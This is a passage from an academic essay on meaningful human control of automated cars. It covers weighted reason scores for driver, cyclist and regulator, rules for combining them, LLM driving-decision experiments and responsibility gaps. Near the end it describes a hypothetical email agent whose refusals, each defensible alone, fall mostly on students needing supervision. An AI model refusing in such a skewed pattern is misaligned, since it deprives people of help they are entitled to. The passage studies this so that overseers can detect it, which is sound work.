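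Adding agents can weaken her position too. Suppose the designers list a passenger separately from the driver, with the same scores. With equal weights, each agent now has a quarter of the total weight. The total for A rises from 0.633 to 0.700, while B stays at 0.600. The weights are still balanced, but the two people in the car together have half the influence. Equal weights are fair only if the list of agents is fair, and the formula does not test this.

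The balance function can show that an agent has no weight, but not that one of the agent's reasons has none, because it does not include the weights that designers give to each agent's own reasons. If the designers gave the cyclist's comfort all the weight within her score and her safety none, the balance function would still be 1. This made no difference in the overtaking simulation, in which each agent had a single reason.

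### Other rules for the same choice

Economists and philosophers have proposed many ways to combine the interests of several people. Several of them would lead the car to choose B.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.633 | 0.600 | A |
| At least 0.5 for everyone | Fails | Passes | B |
| Highest score for the worst-off agent | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Product of the three scores | 0.081 | 0.216 | B |
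| Strict ranking, policymaker first | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Strict ranking, cyclist first | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |

A minimum score is the most direct protection, since no gain to the driver can make up for pushing the cyclist below it. Its main drawback is deadlock, since each agent could veto what the other wants and leave the car with no permissible option. If the minimum were 0.7, the supervisor's threshold, neither trajectory would qualify. The same would happen on the narrow road in the overtaking scenario, where every pass scores below the minimum for the cyclist and prolonged following scores below it for the driver.

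The rule of helping the worst-off first is often called maximin, and philosophers associate it with John Rawls's theory of justice. It nearly always gives an answer, because one trajectory usually has a higher minimum score than the rest. But it can make some people much worse off to benefit others very little. If a third trajectory scored 1 for the policymaker and the driver and 0.59 for the cyclist, maximin would still pick B, which gives the first two 0.4 less each and the cyclist only 0.01 more. Maximin also lets an agent whose formula always gives the lowest scores decide every choice.

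Multiplying the scores is a compromise between these rules and a sum. A very low score pulls the product down sharply, but one agent's gain can still partly offset another's loss. The cyclist's score under A would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.27 before A scored higher than B. Suryana and colleagues already multiply the cyclist's safety and comfort scores, so they could do the same across agents. However, if any agent's score is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other scores. One agent can therefore veto a trajectory, and if every trajectory has a zero for some agent, they all tie.

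A strict ranking puts one agent first and uses the next agent's score only to break a tie. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm is similar, but it ranks reasons rather than people. Strict ranking avoids weighing one person's loss against another's gain. But scores calculated to several decimal places almost never tie, so the first agent would decide nearly every case, and strict ranking would be the worst of the six as a remedy for exclusion.

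The example favours the rules that select B, because it contrasts one neglected person with an even compromise. With other numbers, their requirements look less reasonable, as the third trajectory shows. Still, the example shows that equal weights don't protect anyone from a very low score, and that a rule that does will sometimes block a sensible manoeuvre or give the car no manoeuvre to follow.

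### Combining the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using several rules in sequence. Their planner generates many trajectories, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and then sorts them into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The car chooses only from the best non-empty group.

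If there are valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If there are none, it considers only risk. This fallback prevents deadlock because the car always has a next-best group of trajectories to choose from. In the paper's example, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking would exceed the maximum risk and staying behind would not.

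This limit works more smoothly than a minimum score for each agent would, because it applies only to risk. A driver tired of waiting can't invoke a limit of his own to block the safe option. The policymaker has no score in this design. Traffic rules affect the risk cost only through a judgement about who is responsible for a danger, so the double line would not by itself stop the car from overtaking.

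Within a group, the planner goes back to a weighted sum, but the terms stand for ethical principles and not for agents. As Geisslinger and colleagues set it out, the cost of risk is:

Risk cost = *b* × average risk + *e* × inequality + *m* × greatest harm − *b* × responsibility

The letters *b*, *e* and *m* are weights. Each term favours a different kind of trajectory:

| Term | How the planner calculates it | What it favours |
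|---|---|---|
| Average risk | Adds everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users | The lowest overall danger |
| Inequality | Averages the differences in risk between pairs of road users | An even spread of danger |
| Greatest harm | Takes the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Protection for whoever could be worst off |
| Responsibility | Multiplies each person's risk by his or her share of responsibility for it | Less concern for people who create the danger |

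The terms compensate for one another's flaws. Making the safest people less safe could satisfy the inequality term on its own, but it would worsen the average. The greatest-harm term ignores probability, so on its own it could make the car swerve away from a very unlikely accident into a more likely one.

The responsibility term comes closest to excluding someone. For example, a pedestrian who runs in front of the car counts for less than one who crosses lawfully. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the share of responsibility below 1, because at 1 the algorithm would ignore that person's risk. This limit serves the same purpose as the balance function, but it acts on the trajectories directly and can change which one the algorithm selects.

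Geisslinger and colleagues' printed formula does not quite achieve this. It averages risk over all road users but does not divide the responsibility term by their number. With three road users, each person's risk enters the average with a factor of one third. If the pedestrian's share of responsibility is 0.5, the formula subtracts half of his risk, so his overall factor is minus one sixth. Together, these two terms lower the cost as his risk rises. They can't have intended this, since they say that the algorithm never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would solve the problem. They also accept that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

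Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights for the principles. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared this ethical version with a selfish version that considered only the automated car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical version exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one, but exposed people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The results for harm from simulated accidents were less clear. The ethical and selfish versions did about equally well for people outside the car as a whole, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

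The results show that a car can protect other people better while taking on little extra risk itself, but not that the inequality and greatest-harm terms were responsible. The selfish version gave other people's risk no weight, so a plain sum of everyone's risk would probably have protected them better too. Comparing the balance function with that sum would have been a better test of whether the extra principles help the people whom the sum neglects.

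### What Kirchmair and Paulo object to

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the algorithm in 2023, and Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised it in the same journal later that year. According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo found it not transparent enough about how its designers select ethical principles, how it resolves conflicts between those principles, and how its decisions fit legal and social expectations.

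Geisslinger and colleagues have a partial answer. They released their code and equations, and they justify their choice of principles by citing a European Commission expert group that concluded no single principle was enough. The objection about conflicts is harder to answer. When two principles favour different trajectories, the weights decide between them, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. Readers can therefore see how the algorithm adds up its terms without learning why one term should outweigh another.

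Suryana and colleagues present meaningful human control as a promising way to address these criticisms. Their score makes conflicts easier to understand, because a cyclists' association can interpret a score of 0.1 for the cyclist more easily than a cost for greatest harm. But the score also resolves conflicts using weights that its designers leave open, so most of the objection applies to it too.

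The critics' position is also incomplete. In a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Paulo and Kirchmair write that "Regulation needs to talk to code", but Hölzer objects in a sympathetic review that they only hint at how this could work. A critic who rejects weights still has to offer engineers another rule they can program, and every rule in the comparison above has drawbacks too.

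### Whether different people's scores can be added

A weighted sum also assumes that different people's scores are on a common scale. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 for the driver cancels a loss of 0.1 for the cyclist, which makes sense only if 0.1 means the same for both.

The best-known defence of adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and society both make rational choices under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then a weighted sum of individual utilities represents society's preferences. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so someone has to judge how much a gain to one person matters compared with a gain to another. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's position, with each other's tastes.

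Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each person's welfare more precisely is no substitute for comparing welfare between people. Without such comparisons, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result still holds, and no method of combining people's interests can satisfy a few modest conditions at once. The kind of comparison needed depends on the rule. Adding up welfare requires comparing one person's gains and losses with another's, while maximin requires only identifying who is worst off.

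The weighted score hides these comparisons in the formulas that turn seconds and metres into numbers. Suppose the scores for A and B each describe a single moment, and the designers halve the driver's decay constant from 0.2 to 0.1. His satisfaction then falls more slowly, so his scores rise from 0.9 to 0.95 under A and from 0.6 to 0.77 under B. With equal weights, B now scores higher than A, 0.658 to 0.650. The car therefore passes the cyclist differently, although the weights and the driver's waiting time under each option are unchanged.

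Suryana and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They treat compliance with the law as a matter of degree, and note that some people, such as police officers, may think that a car either obeys the law or doesn't. Such an officer would presumably give a score of 0 to a car entirely in the wrong lane, while their formula gives it 0.50. They suggest studying whether people feel that an automated car is tracking their reasons. Such studies could show whether a formula fits the cyclist's experience, but not how her discomfort compares with the driver's impatience, because that comparison is partly a moral judgement.

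Geisslinger and colleagues have an easier task because they mostly compare harms of the same kind. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and they estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1 using American crash data on serious injuries. The estimate depends on the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and point of impact, but not on age or gender. Separate models cover people inside vehicles and pedestrians and cyclists. Comparing a cyclist's 20% chance of serious injury with a driver's is reasonable, even if the two would suffer differently. But the scale covers only bodily harm, so when the planner adds terms for comfort and travel time, the same difficulty arises as with the weighted score.

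### Adding limits to the score

The best defence of the weighted score is that it is meant to reveal trade-offs and does not have to protect anyone by itself. It reveals a bad trade-off for A, since an engineer who looks at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 can see immediately who loses out from the quick pass.

This is a good reason to publish each agent's score, preferably with the worst moment next to the average, but not to rely on the total, which is the one figure that hides the trade-off. The reply also holds only if a person is looking at the scores. If the car picks the highest total by itself, as Suryana envisages, nobody sees the 0.1 before the car passes the cyclist.

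Designers can deal with that by having the car first discard any trajectory that gives someone less than a minimum score, then use the weighted sum to choose among the rest. Suryana and colleagues' supervisor already does a similar check, comparing each agent's score with a threshold. The car would also need a fallback for when every trajectory fails, such as choosing the one with the least risk of injury.

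It would be sensible to set limits only for physical safety and leave convenience to the weights. The cyclist would then have a guarantee that the driver lacks, but an injury is much worse than a delay, and a limit on waiting could leave the car with no acceptable trajectory. Engineers could still use the balance function to spot lopsided weights before a car goes on sale, although a minimum weight of, say, 0.1 would do this more simply and without distorting the totals.

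The car's choice is as sensitive to the limits as it is to the weights. With a minimum of 0.5, the car takes trajectory B and gives the cyclist more room. With a minimum of 0.1, trajectory A also qualifies, and the car takes it because it has the better total. With a minimum of 0.61, neither trajectory qualifies, so the fallback determines what the car does.

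## Who sets the weights, and for which reasons

Anyone who builds a car around a weighted score must decide whose reasons to include, which of those reasons count, and how much each one counts. Suryana and colleagues leave these decisions open and say that their method does not prescribe ethically correct weights. Adding limits does not avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose the limits too. The possible justification for a weight depends on whether it should reflect what people want or what they have good reason to want.

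### What moves people and what counts

The word "reason" can mean what moves someone to act or what actually counts in favour of an action. Veluwenkamp (2022) calls the first a motivating reason and, following Donald Davidson, takes it to be a state of mind, a belief paired with a desire. The second is a normative reason, which on the dominant view is a fact. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida would be, or about what the facts count in favour of.

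Supporters of meaningful human control had mostly written about motives. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale orders intentions, plans, values and norms, and in a 2018 paper Calvert and colleagues counted anything that can motivate and explain behaviour as a reason. Veluwenkamp objects that none of these is strictly a reason. A person can form a plan that she has good reason to drop, so designers need to know whether the car should respond to the plan or to the reason against it.

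Veluwenkamp argues for the normative reading from the theory of responsibility on which the framework rests. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, but she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. If control meant responding to motives, she would be in control, and so would someone under hypnosis. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, such people are not in control, so the reasons in those theories must be normative. Because the framework's plausibility depends on those theories, its reasons must be normative too. Veluwenkamp also thinks it morally problematic to build systems that track the wrong kind of reasons. A mistake about the weather does Alida little harm, but a car that acts on a driver's mistake could hurt someone.

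Some philosophers, following Bernard Williams, hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Veluwenkamp answers that many of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so even on their view, a car that tracked her actual motives would track the wrong thing. He concedes that others who hold this view could reject his starting point.

The argument about what control should mean is convincing, but a car has no sensor for normative reasons. It can detect what people do, and its designers can build in their own beliefs about what ought to matter. Requiring the car to respond to normative reasons therefore moves the judgement from the driver to whoever writes the software. People's wishes are still some of the best evidence of their reasons, especially when designers know little about those people's circumstances.

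### Should impatience count?

On Veluwenkamp's view, the impatience of a passenger stuck behind the cyclist does not deserve weight merely because she feels it. The facts behind it may deserve some, since people are expecting her at a meeting and her time has value. One expert told Suryana and colleagues that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. Letting a car set off therefore means accepting some risk for the sake of the journey.

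How much the delay matters depends on what the driver loses by it. At half the car's usual speed, each minute behind the cyclist delays the driver by 30 seconds. The driver's formula in the overtaking simulations measures only how long the car has been following closely. It therefore reflects frustration better than loss, since a driver with an hour to spare gets the same score as one about to miss an operation.

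Frustration can matter too, because a motive can create a normative reason. Another expert observed that passengers who feel unsafe may intervene, which can be dangerous. Even if a passenger's fear is groundless, the risk that she will grab the wheel is a good reason to drive more gently.

A driver's wish to save time should therefore get some weight, based on how much harm the delay actually causes, and a driver should not gain influence simply by being less patient than others. A wish to frighten a cyclist for being in the way should get no weight.

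A car that gives no weight to a driver's spite does not exclude him from tracking, because his wish to arrive safely and on time still affects what the car does. One way to check whether someone is excluded is to ask whether the car would behave differently if the same person had a better reason.

The weighted score can represent this distinction, because designers can give one of the driver's reasons a weight of zero within his own score and leave his weight as an agent unchanged. In the overtaking simulation, however, saving time is the driver's only reason, so a designer who thought it should not count on a particular street would have to set the driver's weight as an agent to zero. That would trigger the balance function, as though the designer had wronged him. Giving the driver a second reason, such as arriving safely, would solve this.

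Designers could also misuse the distinction. A manufacturer might exclude a cyclist's unease, calling it irrational because the car's sensors measure the gap precisely. The cyclist may be wrong about the danger, but her distress is real, which is a reason to avoid causing it. Whoever excludes a reason should have to explain why it does not count, and showing that it rests on a mistaken belief is not always enough.

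### When a reason belongs to everyone

Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns whose reasons they are. A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who has it, as when a man visits a woman because she is *his* mother. It is agent-neutral if it holds for anyone in the same circumstances. If he visits her because the visit will produce happiness, he has an equally strong reason to visit anyone else if that would produce as much happiness. Traditional utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral, and many other theories treat a large share of them that way.

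Veluwenkamp argues in three steps that the framework conflicts with such theories:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

He supports the first step with an imaginary weapon that always minimises casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, its aim, however admirable, does not show who should answer for the death. He supports the second by citing the framework's supporters, including Calvert and colleagues, who state that drivers are responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. The third follows from what neutrality means. The danger to a cyclist is a reason for the driver, the designer and the minister alike, so the car's response to it does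 not single out any of them.

A utilitarian could reply that these people can do different things about the danger. The driver can brake, whereas the designer can change the software. That is true, but then we identify who is responsible by each person's position rather than by the reason.

The argument implies that changing an agent's weight in the weighted score could not help or harm anyone, an awkward consequence that Veluwenkamp does not discuss. If every reason counts equally for everyone, a complete score for the driver would include the cyclist's safety, and a complete score for the cyclist would include the driver's delay. All the agents would then have the same score, *S*, and because the agent weights add up to 1, the weighted sum would also be *S*, whatever the weights were. The only way to exclude the cyclist would be to leave out facts about her.

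A utilitarian could still use the formula by letting each score measure how well a person fares. The policymaker would then no longer be one of the agents, since she suffers nothing when a car crosses a line. Her rule would affect the result through the crashes it prevents.

Veluwenkamp offers defenders three options. They can deny that all reasons are neutral, but this rules out moral theories that many philosophers and other people accept. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but theories of individual responsibility no longer support this choice, so it needs a new justification. Or they can drop the second step, so that tracking concerns only which reasons and facts the system responds to, and tracing alone determines who is responsible. He considers this third option the most plausible, and it requires defenders to give up the least. It lets designers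 weigh a cyclist's safety without first settling whose reason it is.

### Replies from within the framework

Suryana and colleagues follow Veluwenkamp in using "reason" only for what justifies an action. Suryana states the same restriction in his dissertation, but then defines all four of his categories of reason as kinds of motivation, which brings back the ambiguity Veluwenkamp complained of.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives a fuller reply, though it is about software agents, not cars. In its main example, a research-group leader lets an agent handle her professional email. She sets a "normative agenda" in advance, which specifies the agent's purposes, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The paper also holds that the agent should track normative reasons, but it ties those reasons to a person's roles. Confidentiality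 binds the leader as a member of her institution, and mentoring binds her as a supervisor. Even if everyone ultimately has reason to respect confidentiality, that consideration enters the agenda through her position, so the agent is tracking *her* reasons.

This reply preserves the link between tracking and responsibility, but, as the paper acknowledges, it works only where a person's role gives her the reasons that the system tracks. It therefore suits an email agent with one owner better than a car on a public road. A driver and a manufacturer both have roles with duties of care, but a cyclist has not delegated anything to the car behind her. Her comfort would enter the agenda only through somebody else's duty to her or an objection she raised herself.

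The account is more useful in explaining why no list of weights can be final. Following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, it assumes that a feature which favours an action in one case can count against it in another. It also assumes that reasonable people will set different agendas in good faith and be unsure of their own. An agenda should therefore be open to revision and challenge, and should show where it is provisional. A fixed weight in a fixed formula cannot easily represent a reason that changes direction, and the interviews with experts contain an example.

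### Which reasons the experts gave

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 people who work on automated vehicles, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. The researchers found them through their professional networks and referrals. They write that the participants came from seven countries, but seven is the number of countries where they sent invitations. Their table of participants lists only four countries: the Netherlands (seven participants), the United States (six), the United Kingdom (four) and Israel (one).

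Open questions came first, about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. The researchers split the answers into statements, identified the reason behind each one, sometimes by inference, and settled disagreements about the coding by discussion. They arrived at 13 categories:

| Area | Categories of reason |
|---|---|
| Safety and control | Minimising risk; continuous control of the vehicle; vigilance of driver and system; handing over control |
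| Rules and society | Obeying regulations; social legitimacy; fairness and equality; adapting to local norms; environmental responsibility |
| People on the road | Managing interactions; comfort; efficiency; acceptance by users and the public |

The areas are only for ease of reading. Five of the categories each came from a single expert, so the list shows the range of reasons better than it shows their importance. Suryana found that the last four interviews added no new categories, which suggests that more interviews with similar experts would have added little. Cyclists or bus drivers might still have added something. He says the findings reflect Western views.

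The experts then watched the clip of the car behind the cyclist. The questions were about what the people on the road *would* do and why, but some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. Those who expected the car to follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected overtaking gave more varied reasons, and several predicted that the driver would take over and pass. One expert thought staying behind was safer, but another thought that holding up traffic created its own risks.

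The paper names six experts who favoured overtaking and one who favoured following. The latter was the only participant with a background in the law on automated vehicles. Later work describes the six as a clear majority of experts. They are a clear majority of the seven named, but the other participants were not asked for a recommendation. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the six, whom it elsewhere describes as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle.

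Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the answers. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car may act pragmatically, provided that it stays fully safe. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure must be justified and tightly limited. These guidelines are sensible, but they do not specify weights. They also put safety ahead of every other aim, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can outweigh a loss of safety.

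Some of the questionnaire's questions came closer to weights. One asked the experts to rank the intentions of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance. Others asked them to imagine being each of these people in turn and to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the car considered that person's intentions at seven moments of an overtaking manoeuvre. The paper leaves the answers for future work. They would need careful handling, because the printed description of the manoeuvre says the car ignores the passenger's wish to arrive on time, even though the car overtakes. The wording matches the description of an earlier clip in which the car stays behind, so it may be a copying error.

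Those answers would still have come from experts imagining how a cyclist feels. The researchers had also told them that the cyclist wanted a safe distance. Nobody took part in the study as the cyclist, and a real one might have said that she mainly wanted the car to stop hovering and go past. The interviews are good evidence of what specialists believe counts, but they leave open whether it does count, and how much.

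### Giving the reasons to a model

With a vision-language model, designers can state reasons in words and let the model weigh them. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a simulated view from the driver's seat and a written description of the traffic. The car had been behind a cyclist for 24 seconds on an otherwise empty road, and each model had to choose whether to stay behind or overtake. Some instructions listed all 13 categories of reason, put physical safety first, and told the model to weigh the others against one another. Some also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the two options as separate branches.

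The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake:

| Model | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons, step by step | Reasons, branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 15 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The written reasons clearly changed the larger models' answers. It is less clear which reasons did so, because the researchers always supplied all 13 together. They also did not test a text of similar length without reasons. Instructions to weigh the law against other aims may work mainly by giving a model permission to break the law.

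The researchers then tested the set-up that agreed best with the experts, GPT-4.1 with branches, in other traffic. With no limit on the length of its explanation, its answer was to overtake in 77% of runs on the empty road and in 93% when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds from a collision. They count the second figure as close agreement with expert judgement, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. It is hard to see why an oncoming car should make overtaking more attractive. The model also took almost 20 seconds on average to answer, more than twice the time to collision.

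For the main test, the researchers kept the oncoming car, varied five factors, and ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers. The model's baseline is an oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, a passenger in no hurry, 12 seconds of following and no limit on the explanation.

| Change from the starting point | Predicted chance of overtaking |
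|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The percentages are rough because the observed rate with the oncoming car 1.7 seconds away was close to zero, so the direction of the effects is more informative. More room made overtaking more likely, as it should. A hurried passenger made it less likely, which is odd on either meaning of "reason" because being late does not count against overtaking. Following the cyclist for longer had no significant effect. The model may still have accounted for the cyclist's discomfort, because even the shortest time tested was above the 10 seconds at which the researchers assume that discomfort begins.

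The limit on the explanation's length had the largest effect. It cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66, while the full increase in the gap to the oncoming car raised them by a factor of about 20. The length limit is nobody's reason for driving one way or another, so a car that tracks human reasons should not drive differently because an engineer asked for a shorter explanation.

Suryana and colleagues present their method as a way to diagnose such unevenness, and it does that well. It also shows that replacing numbers with words does not remove the weights. The model still gave some considerations more influence than others. Nobody had chosen how much influence each would have, and the researchers found out only by running the model 3,600 times.

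### Who should decide

Designers write the formulas and know what the car can do, so they are the obvious candidates to set the weights. In the expert interviews, they appear at every level, from building in values to logging red-light violations. But knowing how a car works does not entitle them to decide how much a cyclist's fear matters. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio made a similar objection to manufacturers choosing which traffic laws to break. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour the person who buys the car. Jason Millar argues that designers who settle deeply personal moral questions for users act paternalistically, much like a doctor who treats a patient without consent.

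Millar's argument supports letting users choose, and one of the experts wanted cars to adapt to what passengers prefer, including whether to overtake. But the consequences fall on other people. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that if everyone could choose how their own car behaves in a crash, each would have an incentive to protect themselves, and all would end up worse off than under a common mandatory setting. The cyclist is even worse off, because she has no setting to choose. Users could reasonably decide how to balance their own comfort against their own time, which affects only the weights within the driver's score. But choosing the agent weights would let the driver decide how much the cyclist counts.

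Regulators can impose a common setting and have a public mandate to do so. They can also write exceptions that a single weight cannot express. One British expert expected the car to pass, saying that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. With this exception, Parliament had in effect already weighed the rule against the delay.

In the weighted score, though, the policymaker is one of the agents. A regulator that set the weights would decide how much its own rule should count relative to everyone else's reasons. Public resistance is another difficulty. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Many also opposed laws that would enforce the sacrifice. The questions were about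 fatal crashes, so people might object less to a rule about giving cyclists more room.

Public deliberation would give a voice to people who neither build cars nor own them, but it may never produce the consensus to which Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights. The Moral Machine, a worldwide online experiment published in 2018, found marked cultural differences in how people thought cars should act in imaginary crashes. A vote could also reproduce the problem in places where drivers far outnumber cyclists. A survey has a further limitation under Veluwenkamp's distinction, because it measures what people want, and a motive does not become a good reason when many people share it. A meeting in which drivers have to justify a close pass to the people they would be passing is better suited to the task.

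None of the four should set the weights alone. The strongest case is for a public authority to decide which agents a car must consider and how much risk the car may impose on them, after hearing from those at risk. To avoid deciding a matter in which it has a stake, the authority could write its traffic rules, including their exceptions, into those limits and give up its separate share of the weights. Manufacturers could propose formulas and weights within the limits and publish them so that others can object.

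Setting the weights once would not be enough, since some faults appear only over many decisions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the email agent declines a series of meetings, each for a reason that is good in isolation, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. A car could likewise have a defensible reason for each close pass, yet favour drivers over cyclists nearly every time. In the paper, the agent's owner looks for such patterns with input from the people affected. The owner of one car would see only her own journeys, so someone with records from many cars would have to look for them, and cyclists would need a way to report what those records miss.

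## Why a score does not settle who is responsible

Records from many cars may show that the cars treat cyclists badly, but that helps little unless someone has to explain the pattern and correct it. The weighted score does not identify such a person because it covers only tracking, and meaningful human control also requires tracing.

Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on an empty road, leaves her plenty of room, and scores 0.9 for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. With equal weights, the balance function is 1 and the total is 0.9. But the car's cameras often miss oncoming vehicles when the sun is low. The engineers who know this work for a supplier and consider the finished car the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer's terms make the driver responsible for everything the car does. The driver has never read them and believes that the car sees better than she does. Nobody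 both understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for them, so the tracing condition fails. The total is still 0.9 because the formula does not include what anyone knows or accepts.

The score also depends on what the car detects. If the software that missed the lorry in Florida had been calculating reason scores, it would have calculated them for a clear road, and they could have stayed high until the impact. An investigator could learn from a log of those scores that the car had registered no obstacle, but not who should have restricted the software to roads without crossing traffic, or who should have checked that the driver was watching.

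### Four responsibility gaps

People can be responsible in several senses, and an automated car may leave a responsibility gap in one sense but not in another. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of gap, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt for automated driving. The driving examples below are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
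| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car hits a cyclist after a software update, and nobody could have foreseen the fault |
| Moral accountability | The ability to understand a system one is part of and explain its behaviour to others | A driver cannot tell a frightened cyclist why the car passed so close |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to understand a system they are responsible for and explain its behaviour to a relevant forum | A minister cannot tell parliament why approved cars keep crossing double lines |
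| Active responsibility | The ability to meet one's obligations concerning the system's behaviour | A safety engineer ought to keep the car off unsuitable roads but has no power to delay its release |

The weighted score could help most with the two accountability gaps, because both concern explanation. A minister with each agent's scores could tell parliament that the cars cross the line because their designers let a driver's delay outweigh a small breach of the rule. A driver could give the cyclist a similar answer if the car put its scores into plain words. Both explanations would cover only the car's choice among the manoeuvres it had evaluated, not why it had failed to detect someone.

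The score would help less with culpability. Published weights might show that a designer had knowingly given cyclists very little influence, which would make it harder for the designer to plead ignorance after a crash. They would not help if nobody could have foreseen the fault that caused the crash. The score would hardly change active responsibility. A low score might alert the safety engineer to a problem, but she would still lack the power to delay the release.

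Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise remedies that address only one dimension of the problem, such as making software more explainable or giving artificial intelligence legal personhood to fill gaps in liability. Some of the causes they identify are not technical, such as private companies taking over public functions or engineers being unaware of their new obligations. A manufacturer could publish excellent scores without addressing those causes.

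### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, the human closest to a failed system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply the term to drivers who face blame, and perhaps legal liability, for something they could not control.

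The fault here is misplaced inclusion, which means holding someone responsible for more than she could control. It often occurs alongside the exclusion of others from responsibility, because blaming the driver takes pressure off the manufacturer. The Arizona operator, the only party to face a criminal penalty, is only a partial example because she could have done her job better.

Suryana cites studies from 2016, 2020 and 2022 as evidence that people often hold drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits left them little chance to respond. A good score could strengthen that tendency. After a crash, a manufacturer might point out that the car had scored 0.9 for the driver and that she had not intervened. But that score shows only that the car's behavior matched her reasons. It doesn't show that she understood the car or could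 have taken over in time.

### Is the real problem a lack of control?

In 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, an autonomous machine sometimes causes harm although nobody did anything wrong. Nobody deserves blame in those cases, so there is no gap in responsibility. In other cases somebody did do wrong, and the blame belongs indirectly to the designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made or permitted the machine.

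They think the real problem is a control gap, which arises when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. The machine's causal control over events then falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate, meaning control that responds to reasons. The study of the three crashes instead uses "control gap" for a situation that nobody can control. The two uses are closely related, since a car that relies on an inattentive driver will keep creating such situations.

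Their argument fits the Florida crash well, because the remedy there was to restrict where Autopilot worked, regardless of who was to blame. It also deals well with the problem of the moral crumple zone. If a driver could not have done better, she is blameless, and investigators should examine the design.

It is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about responsibility. A supplier, a manufacturer and a regulator may each make a decision that seems reasonable to them, and together the decisions may produce a dangerous car. The harm was avoidable, but perhaps no individual could have foreseen it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could call this harm blameless, or they could blame the organisations. Many victims will find the first answer too lenient, and the second requires explaining how an organisation can deserve blame.

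Their argument is also about blame, which is only one of the four kinds of responsibility. A minister who can't explain why her department approved a car has failed in her duty to parliament, even if the car is safe and nobody is to blame. Somebody also has to keep the risk at an acceptable level, which is active responsibility. Closing a control gap therefore depends on closing at least one kind of responsibility gap.

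Santoni de Sio and colleagues go further and claim that responsibility gaps can make driving more dangerous. This is plausible, but they also list the link between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety as a topic for future research. Until someone studies that link, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have the stronger case about what to fix first in a dangerous car, though their argument gives no reason to neglect the question of who will keep it safe afterwards.

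### Matching responsibility to ability

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that engineers can design for:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate.
2. The people and the software have appropriate and compatible representations, for example of each other and of the situation.
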